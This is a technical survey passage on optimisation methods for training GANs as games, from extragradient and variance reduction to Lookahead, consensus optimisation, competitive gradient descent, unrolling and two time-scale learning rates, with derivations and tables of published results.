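The convergence theorems cover the uniform average of the iterates in a monotone game, so they do not explain why the moving average worked better. It probably did so because it combines only networks with similar weights, while a uniform average mixes in very different ones. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues later studied averaging in more depth in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (2018).

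### Coherence: convergence without convexity

Deep networks do not give a monotone F, so Mertikopoulos and colleagues looked for a weaker condition. They call a game coherent if its equilibria are exactly the points ω* that satisfy

F(ω)·(ω − ω*) ≥ 0 for every ω.

In this inequality, F is evaluated at ω instead of ω*. It requires that −F never point away from any equilibrium, wherever the players are. All convex-concave games are coherent. A game is strictly coherent if the left side is positive everywhere except at equilibria, and null-coherent if it is always zero, as for L = θφ.

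Some games are coherent without being convex-concave. Their example is

L = (θ⁴φ² + θ² + 1)(θ²φ⁴ − φ² + 1), with θ and φ between −1 and 1.

At θ = 1, this payoff is 2 at φ = 0, falls to about 1.81 at φ = ±0.58 and rises to 3 at φ = ±1, so it is not concave in φ. Its only equilibrium is (0, 0). Calling the two factors A and B, we can calculate that

F(ω)·ω = 2θ²(1 + θ²φ²)B + 2φ²(1 − θ²φ²)A.

Neither term can be negative in the allowed range, and both are zero only at (0, 0), so the game is strictly coherent. At (1, 0.9), for instance, the discriminator moves away from zero, but the generator's move towards zero outweighs this.

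Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that the last iterate of extragradient, which they call optimistic mirror descent, converges to an equilibrium in every coherent game if the gradients are exact, F is ℓ-Lipschitz and the step sizes stay between a positive constant and a value below 1/ℓ. Their theorem also covers non-Euclidean measures of distance. The players get closer to the equilibrium at every step, but the theorem gives no convergence rate.

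The proof compares the distances before and after a step. Without constraints, expanding the square gives

‖ωₜ₊₁ − ω*‖² ≤ ‖ωₜ − ω*‖² − 2ηF(ωₜ₊½)·(ωₜ₊½ − ω*) − η²(1 − η²ℓ²)‖F(ωₜ)‖².

Coherence ensures that the middle term does not increase the distance, and the last term reduces it if η is below 1/ℓ. On L = θφ, the middle term is zero, ℓ is 1 and ‖F(ω)‖ equals the distance from equilibrium, so the formula gives the factor 1 − η² + η⁴ again.

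With noisy gradients, they proved convergence only for strictly coherent games, which exclude L = θφ, and only with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. They proved the same result under the same conditions for ordinary mirror descent, which includes simultaneous gradient descent-ascent. These theorems therefore show no advantage for the extragradient step when the gradients are noisy, and the step is unnecessary in their non-convex example.

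Coherence is also a strong requirement for a GAN, and even the small GAN discussed earlier, with a two-layer generator and payoff L = φ(1 − ab), does not meet it. That game has an equilibrium at a = b = 1 and φ = 0. At a = b = 0 and φ = ½, the generator's gradients are zero and the critic's gradient pushes φ further from 0, so the combined update points away from the equilibrium.

*Optimistic Dual Extrapolation for Coherent Non-monotone Variational Inequalities* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that at least one point ω* satisfies the inequality used to define coherence. Its method computes one new gradient per iteration. It needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations with exact gradients, or 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations with noisy gradients, to find a point that satisfies the original variational inequality to within ε. Such a point may not be an equilibrium. For example, if L = θ²φ²,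 both gradients are zero at (1, 0), but the discriminator would gain by moving φ in either direction.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues first trained GANs on 16 Gaussian clusters in a grid. Adam and RMSprop oscillated or collapsed during runs of 20,000 iterations, while adding an extragradient step made the generator cover the clusters much more reliably. They then trained a Wasserstein GAN with a DCGAN design on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. On CIFAR-10, averaged over eight seeds, Adam with an extragradient step had a better Inception score and FID than plain Adam after a warm-up period. This agrees with Gidel and colleagues' finding for ExtraAdam on a Wasserstein GAN. Nobody had shown that either GAN was coherent, however.

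### How noise defeats extragradient

The gap between the theorems for exact and noisy gradients matters in practice because GANs train on small random batches. Noise also does more damage in a game than in ordinary minimisation, where a noisy gradient far from a minimum still usually points roughly the right way. In L = θφ, even the exact update direction is at a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium, so a little noise can turn it away from the equilibrium.

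*Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* gives a bilinear game on which extragradient converges with exact gradients but diverges with batches. The payoff is the average of θᵢφᵢ over n data points, and each data point affects only its own pair of parameters. Suppose that the trial step and the real step use independent batches, each containing a fraction p of the data. If a data point is in both batches, its pair takes a proper extragradient step, which multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. If it is only in the second batch, its pair takes an ordinary simultaneous step, with factor 1 + η². Otherwise the pair does not move. The expected factor is therefore

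1 + p(1 − 2p)η² + p²η⁴.

This exceeds 1 whenever a batch contains half of the data or less. With 1% of the data per batch and η = 0.1, the expected squared distance grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 10,000 steps and by a factor of about 18,000 in 100,000 steps. The theorem for noisy averages does not apply to this game because it requires a bounded set and bounded variance, while here the parameters are unbounded and the noise grows with them.

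Using the same batch for both steps would make the method converge on this game, because every pair that moved would take a proper extragradient step. In general, though, reusing the batch biases the gradient at the trial point, because the batch also influenced where that point is. Gidel and colleagues analysed this version and got a weaker bound.

### Variance-reduced extragradient

The same paper's remedy, stochastic variance-reduced extragradient (SVRE), removes much of the noise. From time to time the algorithm saves a snapshot ω_S of both networks and computes the gradient F(ω_S) over the full dataset. It then estimates later gradients from a single data point or batch i by

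Fᵢ(ω) − Fᵢ(ω_S) + F(ω_S).

The first two terms contain nearly the same noise when ω is close to the snapshot, so most of it cancels. The estimate is still correct on average. The algorithm takes a new snapshot after about one pass through the data and uses these estimates for both the trial step and the real step.

The expected squared distance between SVRE's iterates and the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step under several assumptions, including that F is strongly monotone. This theorem does not cover the bilinear game that motivated the method. But in simulations of a similar game with 100 data points, SVRE and its variants were the only methods tested that converged.

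SVRE is expensive. One pass through the data takes about five times as much computation as with ordinary stochastic gradient steps, because of the full gradients, the extra gradients at the snapshot and the trial steps. The researchers trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers and reported these best FIDs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating Adam | 21.70 | 5.66 |
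| Extragradient with Adam | 18.65 | 5.14 |
| SVRE | 23.56 | 4.81 |
| Extragradient with Adam, then SVRE | 16.77 | 4.88 |

On CIFAR-10, SVRE alone was worse than both Adam methods. The best result came from starting SVRE at the point where extragradient with Adam had its best score. SVRE's clearest advantage was stability. Extragradient with Adam eventually collapsed in every run with these deeper networks, and it needed five discriminator steps per generator step and a learning-rate schedule to get good scores. SVRE used one discriminator step per generator step and a constant step size, and it never collapsed. However, it took longer to converge and combined poorly with Adam.

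### A large trial step and a small real step

Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, found a much cheaper change. (This is a different Hsieh from the co-author of Mirror-GAN.) They added independent noise with variance σ² to the generator's gradient on L = θφ. The expected squared distance after an extragradient step is then

(1 − η² + η⁴) × (the distance before the step, squared) + η²(1 + η²)σ².

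The pull towards the equilibrium and the noise are both proportional to η² for small steps. Reducing η therefore slows the players down without bringing them closer to the equilibrium in the long run. With a fixed η, the expected squared distance settles at σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), which is 1.02σ² at η = 0.1 and slightly above σ² at η = 0.01. Hsieh and colleagues proved that no schedule of shrinking step sizes makes this distance go to zero.

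Their solution uses a larger step size γ for the trial step than the η of the real step:

ωₜ₊½ = ωₜ − γF(ωₜ)
ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ₊½).

Now the pull is proportional to γη, while the noise is still proportional to η². At γ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, each step multiplies the squared distance by about 0.9901 before noise is added, the same factor as ordinary extragradient at η = 0.1. But the expected squared distance settles at 0.013σ² instead of 1.02σ², about 80 times lower, for the same amount of computation.

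To converge fully, both players must reduce η faster than γ. Hsieh and colleagues proved convergence with probability 1 if the sum of γη over all steps is infinite while the sums of η² and γ²η are finite. Equal step sizes cannot satisfy these conditions, because γη would equal η². The theorem requires a Lipschitz F, a small enough γ and the inequality from the definition of coherence. The inequality need not be strict, so the theorem covers the bilinear games that Mertikopoulos and colleagues' theorem for noisy gradients left out.

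For bilinear games, a constant γ and an η proportional to 1/t reduce the expected squared distance at the rate 1/t. For other games that satisfy the theorem's conditions, the proven rate is 1/t^(1/3) if ‖F(ω)‖ is at least a constant times the distance from the solutions. At these rates, reducing the squared distance tenfold takes 10 times as many steps in a bilinear game and 1,000 times as many in the other games. In the paper's simulations, a bilinear game and a small GAN that learns a Gaussian distribution converged only with the larger trial step. These tests support the theory but do not show how the method would affect image quality.

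### Lookahead-minmax

Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues (2020), in *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax*, used averaging to change the training path itself. A moving average is a separate copy of the networks, so it cannot stop the players from diverging. Lookahead-minmax runs any training method for k steps, from ω to ω̃, and then moves both players part of the way back:

ω ← ω + α(ω̃ − ω).

With α = 0.5, the players restart from the midpoint between two positions. If they are circling the equilibrium, this midpoint lies inside the circle and is therefore closer to the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues introduced the Lookahead algorithm in 2019 for networks with a single loss.

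On L = θφ with k = 2 simultaneous gradient steps, one round of Lookahead multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − αη²)² + 4α²η².

This is below 1 only if α is less than 2/(4 + η²), which is slightly under ½. With the usual α = 0.5 and k = 2, the players therefore still diverge, though extremely slowly. With k = 5 and η = 0.1, the same kind of calculation gives a factor of 0.963 per round, so they converge. The right k depends on how fast the players rotate, which is unknown for a deep GAN.

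Chavdarova and colleagues proved that if a training method converges near an equilibrium, it also does so with Lookahead. They did not prove that Lookahead speeds up convergence, or that it makes a diverging method converge in general. In simulations of the noisy bilinear game from the SVRE paper, Lookahead with gradient steps converged, while extragradient and ExtraAdam did not.

They then trained residual networks with Adam for 500,000 iterations, using k = 5 with alternating steps and k = 5,000 with extragradient. The table gives the best FIDs, averaged over five runs, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For Lookahead, the moving average includes only the restart points.

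| Method | CIFAR-10, no averaging | CIFAR-10, moving average | ImageNet, no averaging | ImageNet, moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating Adam | 21.37 ± 1.60 | 16.92 ± 1.16 | 15.63 ± 0.46 | 14.16 ± 0.27 |
| Extragradient with Adam | 18.49 ± 0.99 | 15.47 ± 1.82 | 15.48 ± 0.44 | 14.15 ± 0.63 |
| Lookahead with alternating Adam | 16.74 ± 0.46 | 12.67 ± 0.57 | 14.37 ± 0.20 | 12.53 ± 0.06 |
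| Lookahead with extragradient and Adam | 15.25 ± 0.30 | 13.39 ± 0.23 | 14.53 ± 0.27 | 14.09 ± 0.28 |

On ImageNet, extragradient alone made almost no difference, although it took twice as much computation per iteration as alternating steps. On CIFAR-10, it improved the FID by 2.88, while keeping a moving average alone improved it by 4.45. Lookahead helped in every comparison, and combining it with alternating steps gave the best averaged results on both datasets.

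Lookahead needs no extra gradients. It stores one more copy of each network, which takes the same memory as a moving average, and updates that copy only once every k steps. The methods without Lookahead always diverged eventually, even with five discriminator steps per generator step, while runs with Lookahead diverged only a few times and later in training.

With large k, the image scores often improved sharply just after the players moved back. Chavdarova and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks rotate around a better point. The jump fits that explanation, but averaging out batch noise could also produce it. On handwritten digits, where ordinary training was already stable, Lookahead reduced the FID of alternating Adam from 0.094 to 0.053. A moving average brought the two methods to 0.031 and 0.029, which removed nearly all the difference.

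Chavdarova and colleagues' best single CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 12.19, compared with a published 14.73 for BigGAN, which used class labels, about 30 times as many parameters and batches 16 times as large. The network designs also differed and the comparison covers only one small dataset, so it does not isolate the effect of Lookahead. Chavdarova and colleagues also cite an average FID of 12.56 from Yazıcı and colleagues' study of averaging, which used a network about 3.5 times as large as theirs and a different way of computing FID.

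## Update rules that account for the opponent's response (2016 to 2026)

An extragradient step moves both players and recomputes the gradients to see how they change. Second derivatives contain much the same information, so a player can also use them to calculate how its opponent's next move will affect it. From 2016 on, several groups built update rules on this idea. Some correct both players' gradients, and others treat one player as a leader and the other as a follower that responds.

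### Pull and rotation

As in the previous section, F(ω) = (∇_θ L, −∇_φ L), and the players move in the direction −F. The Jacobian J is the matrix of F's derivatives. L_θθ and L_φφ are the second derivatives of L with respect to θ and φ, and B contains the mixed second derivatives, which describe how ∇_θ L changes as φ changes. In a zero-sum game, J has the rows (L_θθ, B) and (−Bᵀ, −L_φφ).

In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) split this matrix into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. In a zero-sum game, S contains only L_θθ and −L_φφ, and A contains only B and −Bᵀ. S pulls the players towards a resting point or pushes them away from it, while A turns them around it, because Av is perpendicular to v for every vector v.

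For L = θφ, S is zero and only the rotation is left. For L = θ² − φ², A is zero and both players simply slide to (0, 0). Most games have both parts, and a strong rotation then limits the step size even where the pull is in the right direction. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derived the limit. If J has eigenvalues a ± ib at an equilibrium, simultaneous gradient steps converge nearby only if

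η < 2a/(a² + b²).

Balduzzi and colleagues' example is equivalent to L = ½θ² + 10θφ − ½φ², where a = 1 and b = 10. The limit on the step size η is 0.0198, compared with 2 if there were no rotation. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.990 at η = 0.01 and by 1.04 at η = 0.032. Mescheder and colleagues also computed the eigenvalues for a small GAN trained on eight Gaussian clusters. Near the end of training, most of them lay close to the imaginary axis, so the rotation was much stronger than the pull towards the equilibrium.

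### Consensus optimisation

Mescheder and colleagues' remedy adds the penalty (γ/2)‖F‖² to both players' losses, so that both of them work to shrink both gradients. They called this consensus optimisation. The gradient of the penalty is γJᵀF, which gives

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − η(F + γJᵀF).

On L = θφ, JᵀF is simply (θ, φ), so the update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηγ)θₜ − ηφₜ
φₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηγ)φₜ + ηθₜ.

With η = ½ and γ = 1, one step from (1, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), which reduces the squared distance from the origin from 1 to 0.5. An ordinary simultaneous step would raise it to 1.25. With γ = η, the rule is identical to the extragradient step on this game.

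The theorem guarantees that the players in a zero-sum game converge to a local equilibrium if they start close enough to it, J is invertible there and η is small enough. A larger γ also reduces the ratio of rotation to pull, which permits larger steps.

A serious side effect of the penalty is that it pulls the players towards any point where the gradients vanish. For L = −θ² + φ², both gradients are zero at (0, 0), but each player is at its worst possible choice. Ordinary gradient steps move away from this point. With the penalty, F + γJᵀF = (4γ − 2)(θ, φ), so consensus optimisation converges to it for any γ above ½ and a small enough η. Mescheder and colleagues warned that a high γ can cause this, and repeated the warning in their 2018 study of small GANs.

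The method also needs second derivatives, because it differentiates through the norm of a gradient, and this takes an extra backward pass through both networks. Random batches bias the penalty, because the expected square of a noisy gradient equals the true square plus the variance. The penalty therefore also steers the players towards parameters where the gradient noise is small. Mescheder and colleagues note that this bias is inversely proportional to the batch size.

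In their eight-cluster test, the generator's output jumped from cluster to cluster for 20,000 iterations under simultaneous steps, but settled on all eight under consensus optimisation with γ = 10. On CIFAR-10, they used consensus optimisation to train a DCGAN-like network without batch normalisation, a standard stabilising layer. Its final Inception score was slightly higher than that of a DCGAN trained with batch normalisation and alternating steps, and the gap was wider with four convolutional layers than with three. But they found the method less stable on deeper networks, where gradients differ greatly in size between layers and a single penalty does not suit them all.

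### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi and colleagues kept only the part of the correction that deals with rotation:

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − η(F + λAᵀF).

The name, symplectic gradient adjustment, comes from the branch of geometry that describes orbits in mechanics. The added term is always perpendicular to F. It is zero when the game has no rotation, so on L = −θ² + φ² the players correctly move away from (0, 0). On L = θφ, where J = A, the update is the same as consensus optimisation with γ = λ. Each step requires two products of a second-derivative matrix with a vector, which take about as much computation as two more backward passes.

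Balduzzi and colleagues proved that if S is positive semidefinite and λ is below 4 divided by the spread of S's eigenvalues, a small adjusted step never increases ‖F‖. This result concerns the direction of the step and does not establish full convergence.

The paper's GAN test used 16 Gaussian clusters in a four-by-four grid and networks with six layers of 384 units. With simultaneous steps using the optimiser RMSProp, the generator collapsed onto a few clusters and later moved between them. With the adjusted steps, it learned the right distribution within 8,000 iterations, and consensus optimisation did about equally well. The paper doesn't include a test on images.

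### Negative momentum

Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, found a correction that needs no second derivatives. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous movement to each step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇_θ L(θₜ, φₜ) + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

In ordinary minimisation, β is usually positive, which speeds up movement in a consistent direction. In a rotating game, a positive β carries the players outwards, whereas a negative β acts like friction.

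On L = θφ, negative momentum works only if the players alternate updates. Gidel and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates diverge for every positive value of the momentum coefficient β and for small negative ones, and numerical checks over a grid of settings found no value of β that made them converge. For alternating updates, they set β = −½ for the generator and 0 for the discriminator, and proved exponential convergence for every bilinear game with an equilibrium if the step size η is at most 1 divided by the largest singular value of the game's matrix B.

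The first step from rest is unchanged because there is no previous movement to reverse. With η = ½, it goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). In the long run, each step multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − 2η²/9 for small η, which is 0.998 at η = 0.1. The published bound has η²/4 in place of 2η²/9, which slightly overstates the speed of convergence for this game. After 100 steps, about 80% of the squared distance remains, compared with 36% for optimistic steps.

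The momentum term is zero once the players stop, so it creates no new resting points, though it can make existing ones more attractive.

Gidel and colleagues trained residual networks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), using alternating steps and the original, saturating loss. They fixed the generator's momentum at 0.5 and varied the discriminator's. Negative values generally gave better samples and higher Inception scores. These runs do not test the proof directly, because it uses negative momentum for one player and none for the other. The results do fit a trend that Gidel and colleagues point out, in which published GANs had used less and less momentum over the years and some of the most successful used none.

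### Competitive gradient descent

A gradient step minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty on the distance moved. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, observed that a linear approximation leaves out any interaction between the players. They added the simplest term that includes it, Δθ·BΔφ, and let both players move to the exact equilibrium of this small local game:

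θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(I + η²BBᵀ)⁻¹(∇_θ L + ηB∇_φ L)
φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + η(I + η²BᵀB)⁻¹(∇_φ L − ηBᵀ∇_θ L).

The inverse comes from each player repeatedly anticipating the other's response. If each player assumes that the other keeps its parameters fixed, the result is gradient descent-ascent. If each assumes that the other takes an ordinary gradient step, the term ηB∇_φ L appears. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely gives a series whose sum is the formula above.

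On L = θφ, B is 1 and the update simplifies to

θₜ₊₁ = (θₜ − ηφₜ)/(1 + η²)
φₜ₊₁ = (φₜ + ηθₜ)/(1 + η²).

Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1/(1 + η²), so the players converge at any step size. From (1, 0) with η = ½, they reach (0.8, 0.4). This update is the proximal point step, which optimistic and extragradient methods approximate.

Schäfer and Anandkumar's main claim is that their method is robust to strong interaction between the players. They tested L = αθφ with η = 0.2 and γ = λ = 1. The table gives the long-run factor, calculated from the formulas, by which each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium.

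| Method | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.04 | 1.36 | 2.44 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.96 | 1.12 | 5.50 |
| Consensus optimisation and symplectic adjustment | 0.68 | 1.00 | 39.9 |
| Alternating steps, β = −½ for the generator | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Competitive gradient descent | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Their simulations were consistent with this: at α = 3, optimistic steps diverged and the two gradient corrections oscillated widely, and at α = 6, every method they tried except competitive gradient descent diverged. They did not try negative momentum, which also converges at α = 6.

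The local theorem likewise limits η relative to each player's own curvature, L_θθ and L_φφ, but not relative to B, and a larger B only speeds up convergence. However, each update requires solving a system of linear equations. Schäfer and Anandkumar used the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of B with vectors, and stopped once the error was small. The number of products therefore rises with the strength of the interaction.

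*Competitive Gradient Descent* compared the methods on a GAN that learns two Gaussian clusters, using RMSProp and four step sizes between 0.005 and 0.4. Competitive gradient descent covered both clusters at all four. The symplectic adjustment, consensus optimisation and optimistic steps all cycled and then diverged, and a smaller step of 0.001 did not help. *Reproducibility Challenge NeurIPS 2019 Report on "Competitive Gradient Descent"* (2020) mostly reproduced the results, including this one, but two clusters are a very small test for a method meant for GANs. On a second problem, estimating a covariance matrix, competitive gradient descent converged about as fast as optimistic steps at the same step size. It tolerated larger steps, which made it more than twice as fast even after counting the inner solver's work.

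Schäfer and Anandkumar also showed that, to leading order, the generator's step in each method is the ordinary one plus a multiple of −B∇_φ L, which stops the circling. Consensus optimisation also adds a multiple of −L_θθ∇_θ L, and optimistic steps add the same term with the opposite sign. This explains why, on L = θ² − φ² at small step sizes, consensus optimisation converges faster and optimistic steps converge more slowly.

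### Points that repel weakly

All these corrections share a weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues found it in their own method, using a game equivalent to

L = θφ − (c/2)θ² + (c/2)φ²,

with a small positive c. At (0, 0) both players are again at their worst choices, so S pushes them away, but only weakly, while A rotates them. Simultaneous gradient steps leave the point. The symplectic adjustment adds an inward pull of strength λ, and for small steps it converges to the point whenever λ is larger than c. Competitive gradient descent does the same thing. Its factor is (1 + ηc)²/(1 + η²), which is 0.965 at η = 0.2 and c = 0.01.

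Every method in the table that converges exponentially on L = θφ, including optimistic and extragradient steps, must fail this way for some c. As c shrinks, the method's behaviour approaches its behaviour on L = θφ, so it still converges when c is small enough. A rule that removes rotation can therefore converge to a weakly repelling point as well as to one that neither attracts nor repels.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed switching the sign of λ when a test indicates that the nearby resting point repels the players. Their test adds a constant of 0.1, which outweighs the other terms close to a resting point. For c = 0.01, the rule sets λ = 1 whenever the players are within about 2.1 of (0, 0), so they still converge to it.

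### Why the order of play matters

So far both players have had equal roles. But min_θ max_φ L describes a game in which the generator chooses first and the discriminator responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. In a convex-concave game with bounded parameter sets, the order makes no difference to the value. In other games it can change the answer completely. Consider

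L = −½θ² + 2θφ − ½φ².

If the discriminator responds to θ, its best choice is φ = 2θ and the payoff becomes 1.5θ², so the generator should choose θ = 0. If the generator responds to φ instead, it can make the payoff as low as it likes by moving θ far enough away. The point (0, 0) is therefore a good outcome for a leading generator but not an equilibrium, because with φ fixed at 0 the generator would gain by leaving. (Researchers call it a local minimax point.)

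In gradient training, the learning rates reflect the order of play. With small steps, the players converge to (0, 0) in this game if the discriminator's rate is higher than the generator's, and spiral away if it is lower.

### Unrolled GANs

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave the generator a view of the discriminator's response. Before each generator update, the algorithm simulates K discriminator steps,

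φᵏ⁺¹ = φᵏ + η ∇_φ L(θ, φᵏ), starting from φ⁰ = φ,

and the generator then takes a gradient step on L(θ, φᴷ). The real discriminator takes one ordinary step from φ, and the algorithm discards the simulated ones.

This is different from training the discriminator for K extra steps. The simulated φᴷ depends on θ, so the generator's gradient has two terms:

∇_θ L(θ, φᴷ) + (dφᴷ/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ L(θ, φᴷ).

Extra discriminator steps provide only the first term. The second describes how the discriminator would change if the generator moved. Metz and colleagues argued that this term discourages mode collapse, because the generator's update can then account for the fall in score that would follow if its samples moved to one high-scoring point. As K goes to infinity, the second term vanishes, because ∇_φ L is zero once the discriminator reaches its optimum.

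On L = θφ with K = 1, the simulated discriminator is φ + ηθ and the generator's gradient is φ + 2ηθ. The gradient's first term, which treats the simulated discriminator as fixed, contributes φ + ηθ, and the second, which accounts for its dependence on θ, contributes the other ηθ. The players would circle forever with only the first term, as they do with alternating steps. Adding the second term means that, in the long run, the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − η² per step. For example, one step from (1, 0) with η = ½ ends at (0.5, 0.5). With K = 5 and η = 0.1, the long-run factor is 0.91.

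The main test used stacked MNIST, which has 1,000 possible classes. The table gives the number of classes each generator covered, with standard errors, for discriminators a quarter and half the size of the generator.

| Unrolling steps | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 ± 21 | 628 ± 141 |
| 1 | 65 ± 35 | 524 ± 56 |
| 5 | 236 ± 63 | 732 ± 45 |
| 10 | 327 ± 75 | 817 ± 38 |

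The gain from ten steps is nearly four standard errors for the smaller discriminator but only about 1.3 for the larger one, because ordinary training varied so much between runs there. Chekhov GAN made a similar gain with ten past opponents. Metz and colleagues shrank the networks because models of reasonable size covered all 1,000 classes without unrolling. They suggest that unrolling makes a weak discriminator act like a stronger one.

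Metz and colleagues measured how closely each generator could reproduce CIFAR-10 training images, as Grnarova and colleagues later did, using five runs for every setting. The mean squared error fell from 0.0231 without unrolling to 0.0181 with ten steps. Of the four settings, ten steps gave the best reconstruction for 61% of the images, and ordinary training for 0.6%. The samples looked equally good, so the gain was in variety. Unrolling did not always help, however, and a single step made the colours less varied in a test on coloured digits. The computation grows linearly with the number of unrolled steps, K, because the computer must differentiate through each one.

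### Two learning rates

Heusel and colleagues proposed the two time-scale update rule (TTUR), which lets the discriminator respond with much less computation by giving the two networks separate learning rates. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator stays near its best response.

Their theorem covers noisy gradients and GANs that are not zero-sum. Both learning rates must shrink at suitable speeds, and the generator's must become negligible compared with the discriminator's. The gradients must be Lipschitz, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, and the parameters must stay bounded. The strongest assumption is that the discriminator settles at a stable point for every fixed θ, and that the generator also settles if the discriminator stays at its stable point as θ changes. Under these conditions, the players converge with probability 1.

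L = θφ violates that assumption, because for a fixed positive θ the discriminator's φ grows forever. Unequal learning rates alone do not help, since Gidel and colleagues showed that convergence on bilinear games depends only on the product of the two rates. Weight decay on φ helps by changing the objective to L = θφ − (c/2)φ². The discriminator then settles at φ = θ/c, and the generator minimises θ²/(2c).

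Two time-scale training can converge to a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium, contrary to Heusel and colleagues' conclusion. The game L = −½θ² + 2θφ − ½φ² satisfies the assumption about stable responses, but a fast discriminator leads the players to (0, 0), which is not a local Nash equilibrium. *HessianFR* (2022), a paper on leader-follower training, warns that two time-scale training may reach points that are not even local minimax points.

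Heusel and colleagues ran each setting eight times and reported the best FIDs. "Ratio" is the discriminator's learning rate divided by the generator's.

| Model and dataset | One rate | Two rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, celebrity faces | 21.4 | 12.5 | 0.02 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 0.2 |
| DCGAN, house numbers | 21.4 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 70.4 | 57.5 | 0.1 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 29.3 | 24.8 | 3 |
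| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 20.5 | 9.5 | 3 |

Using two learning rates gave better results in every comparison, though the identical figures for faces and house numbers look like a copying error. The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the generator had the higher rate in all four DCGAN runs, by a factor of 50 on faces. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other. That may be true, but if so, these runs cannot confirm that a faster discriminator is what helps. Searching over two rates instead of one also gives more chances of finding a good setting.

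The WGAN-GP runs use the faster critic, but they also take one critic step per generator step instead of five. The methods were compared at similar running times, so the gain comes from both changes together.

### Follow-the-ridge and Stackelberg gradients

A leader-follower method can also use second derivatives to keep the discriminator at its best response. Imagine the payoff as a landscape in which the points with ∇_φ L = 0 form a ridge. When the generator moves by Δθ, the discriminator must move by −L_φφ⁻¹BᵀΔθ to stay on it. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, added this movement to the discriminator's ordinary step:

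θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η_θ ∇_θ L
φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + η_φ ∇_φ L + η_θ L_φφ⁻¹Bᵀ∇_θ L.

The method is called follow-the-ridge. Its formula is undefined for L = θφ, because L_φφ is zero and there is no ridge. For L = θφ − ½φ², the ridge is the line φ = θ. From (1, 1) with both rates at 0.1, an ordinary simultaneous step moves to (0.9, 1), while follow-the-ridge moves to (0.9, 0.9), which is still on the ridge.

Wang and colleagues proved that the method converges locally to local minimax points and to no others, so it avoids the spurious fixed points of the earlier corrections. They also report better convergence in GAN training than with other recent minimax methods. The method requires the inverse of L_φφ, a matrix with as many rows as the discriminator has parameters. Applying this inverse takes a lot of computation and is unreliable where the discriminator's payoff is nearly flat. Researchers still consider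 the method for other generative models, and *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) gives a version for a quantum model.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) puts the correction on the leader instead. The follower takes ordinary gradient steps, and the leader uses its total derivative, which includes the follower's reaction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇_θ L − B L_φφ⁻¹∇_φ L).

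For L = −½θ² + 2θφ − ½φ², the expression in brackets equals 3θ for every φ. This is the exact slope of the leader's true payoff, 1.5θ². The paper's GAN experiment produced realistic handwritten digits after 2,900 batches. It was mainly meant to show that an update with second derivatives and an inverse is feasible for networks with millions of parameters, not that the update makes better images.

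### Feedback controllers

Some researchers treat GAN training as a physical system that needs a controller. In *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) describe the players by their velocities and add friction of strength λ and a coupling of strength β between the players. They prove that if λ is more than twice the bound on L's second derivatives, the velocities shrink exponentially for any β.

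That proves that the players stop, but not that they stop at an equilibrium, because in this model they can rest at any point once their velocity is zero. For example, if L = θφ, λ = 3 and β = 0, players that start at (1, 0) with the velocity that gradient descent-ascent would give come to rest at (0.9, 0.3), although the only equilibrium is (0, 0).

The algorithm that Luo and colleagues print is also different from the model. If both players have the same number of parameters, it reduces to

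θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(1 − λ)∇_θ L + ηβ∇_φ L
φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + η(1 − λ)∇_φ L + ηβ∇_θ L.

The friction now acts as a smaller step size. On L = θφ, each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 + ηβ)² + η²(1 − λ)², so the players diverge for every positive β. On L = −θφ, which is the same game with the sign of φ reversed, the first term becomes (1 − ηβ)² and the players can converge. Luo and colleagues report convergence on a one-parameter GAN whose original payoff behaves like a multiple of −θφ near its equilibrium. In a deep GAN, the coupling pairs generator and discriminator weights by index. This pairing is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect it to pull the players consistently towards equilibrium.

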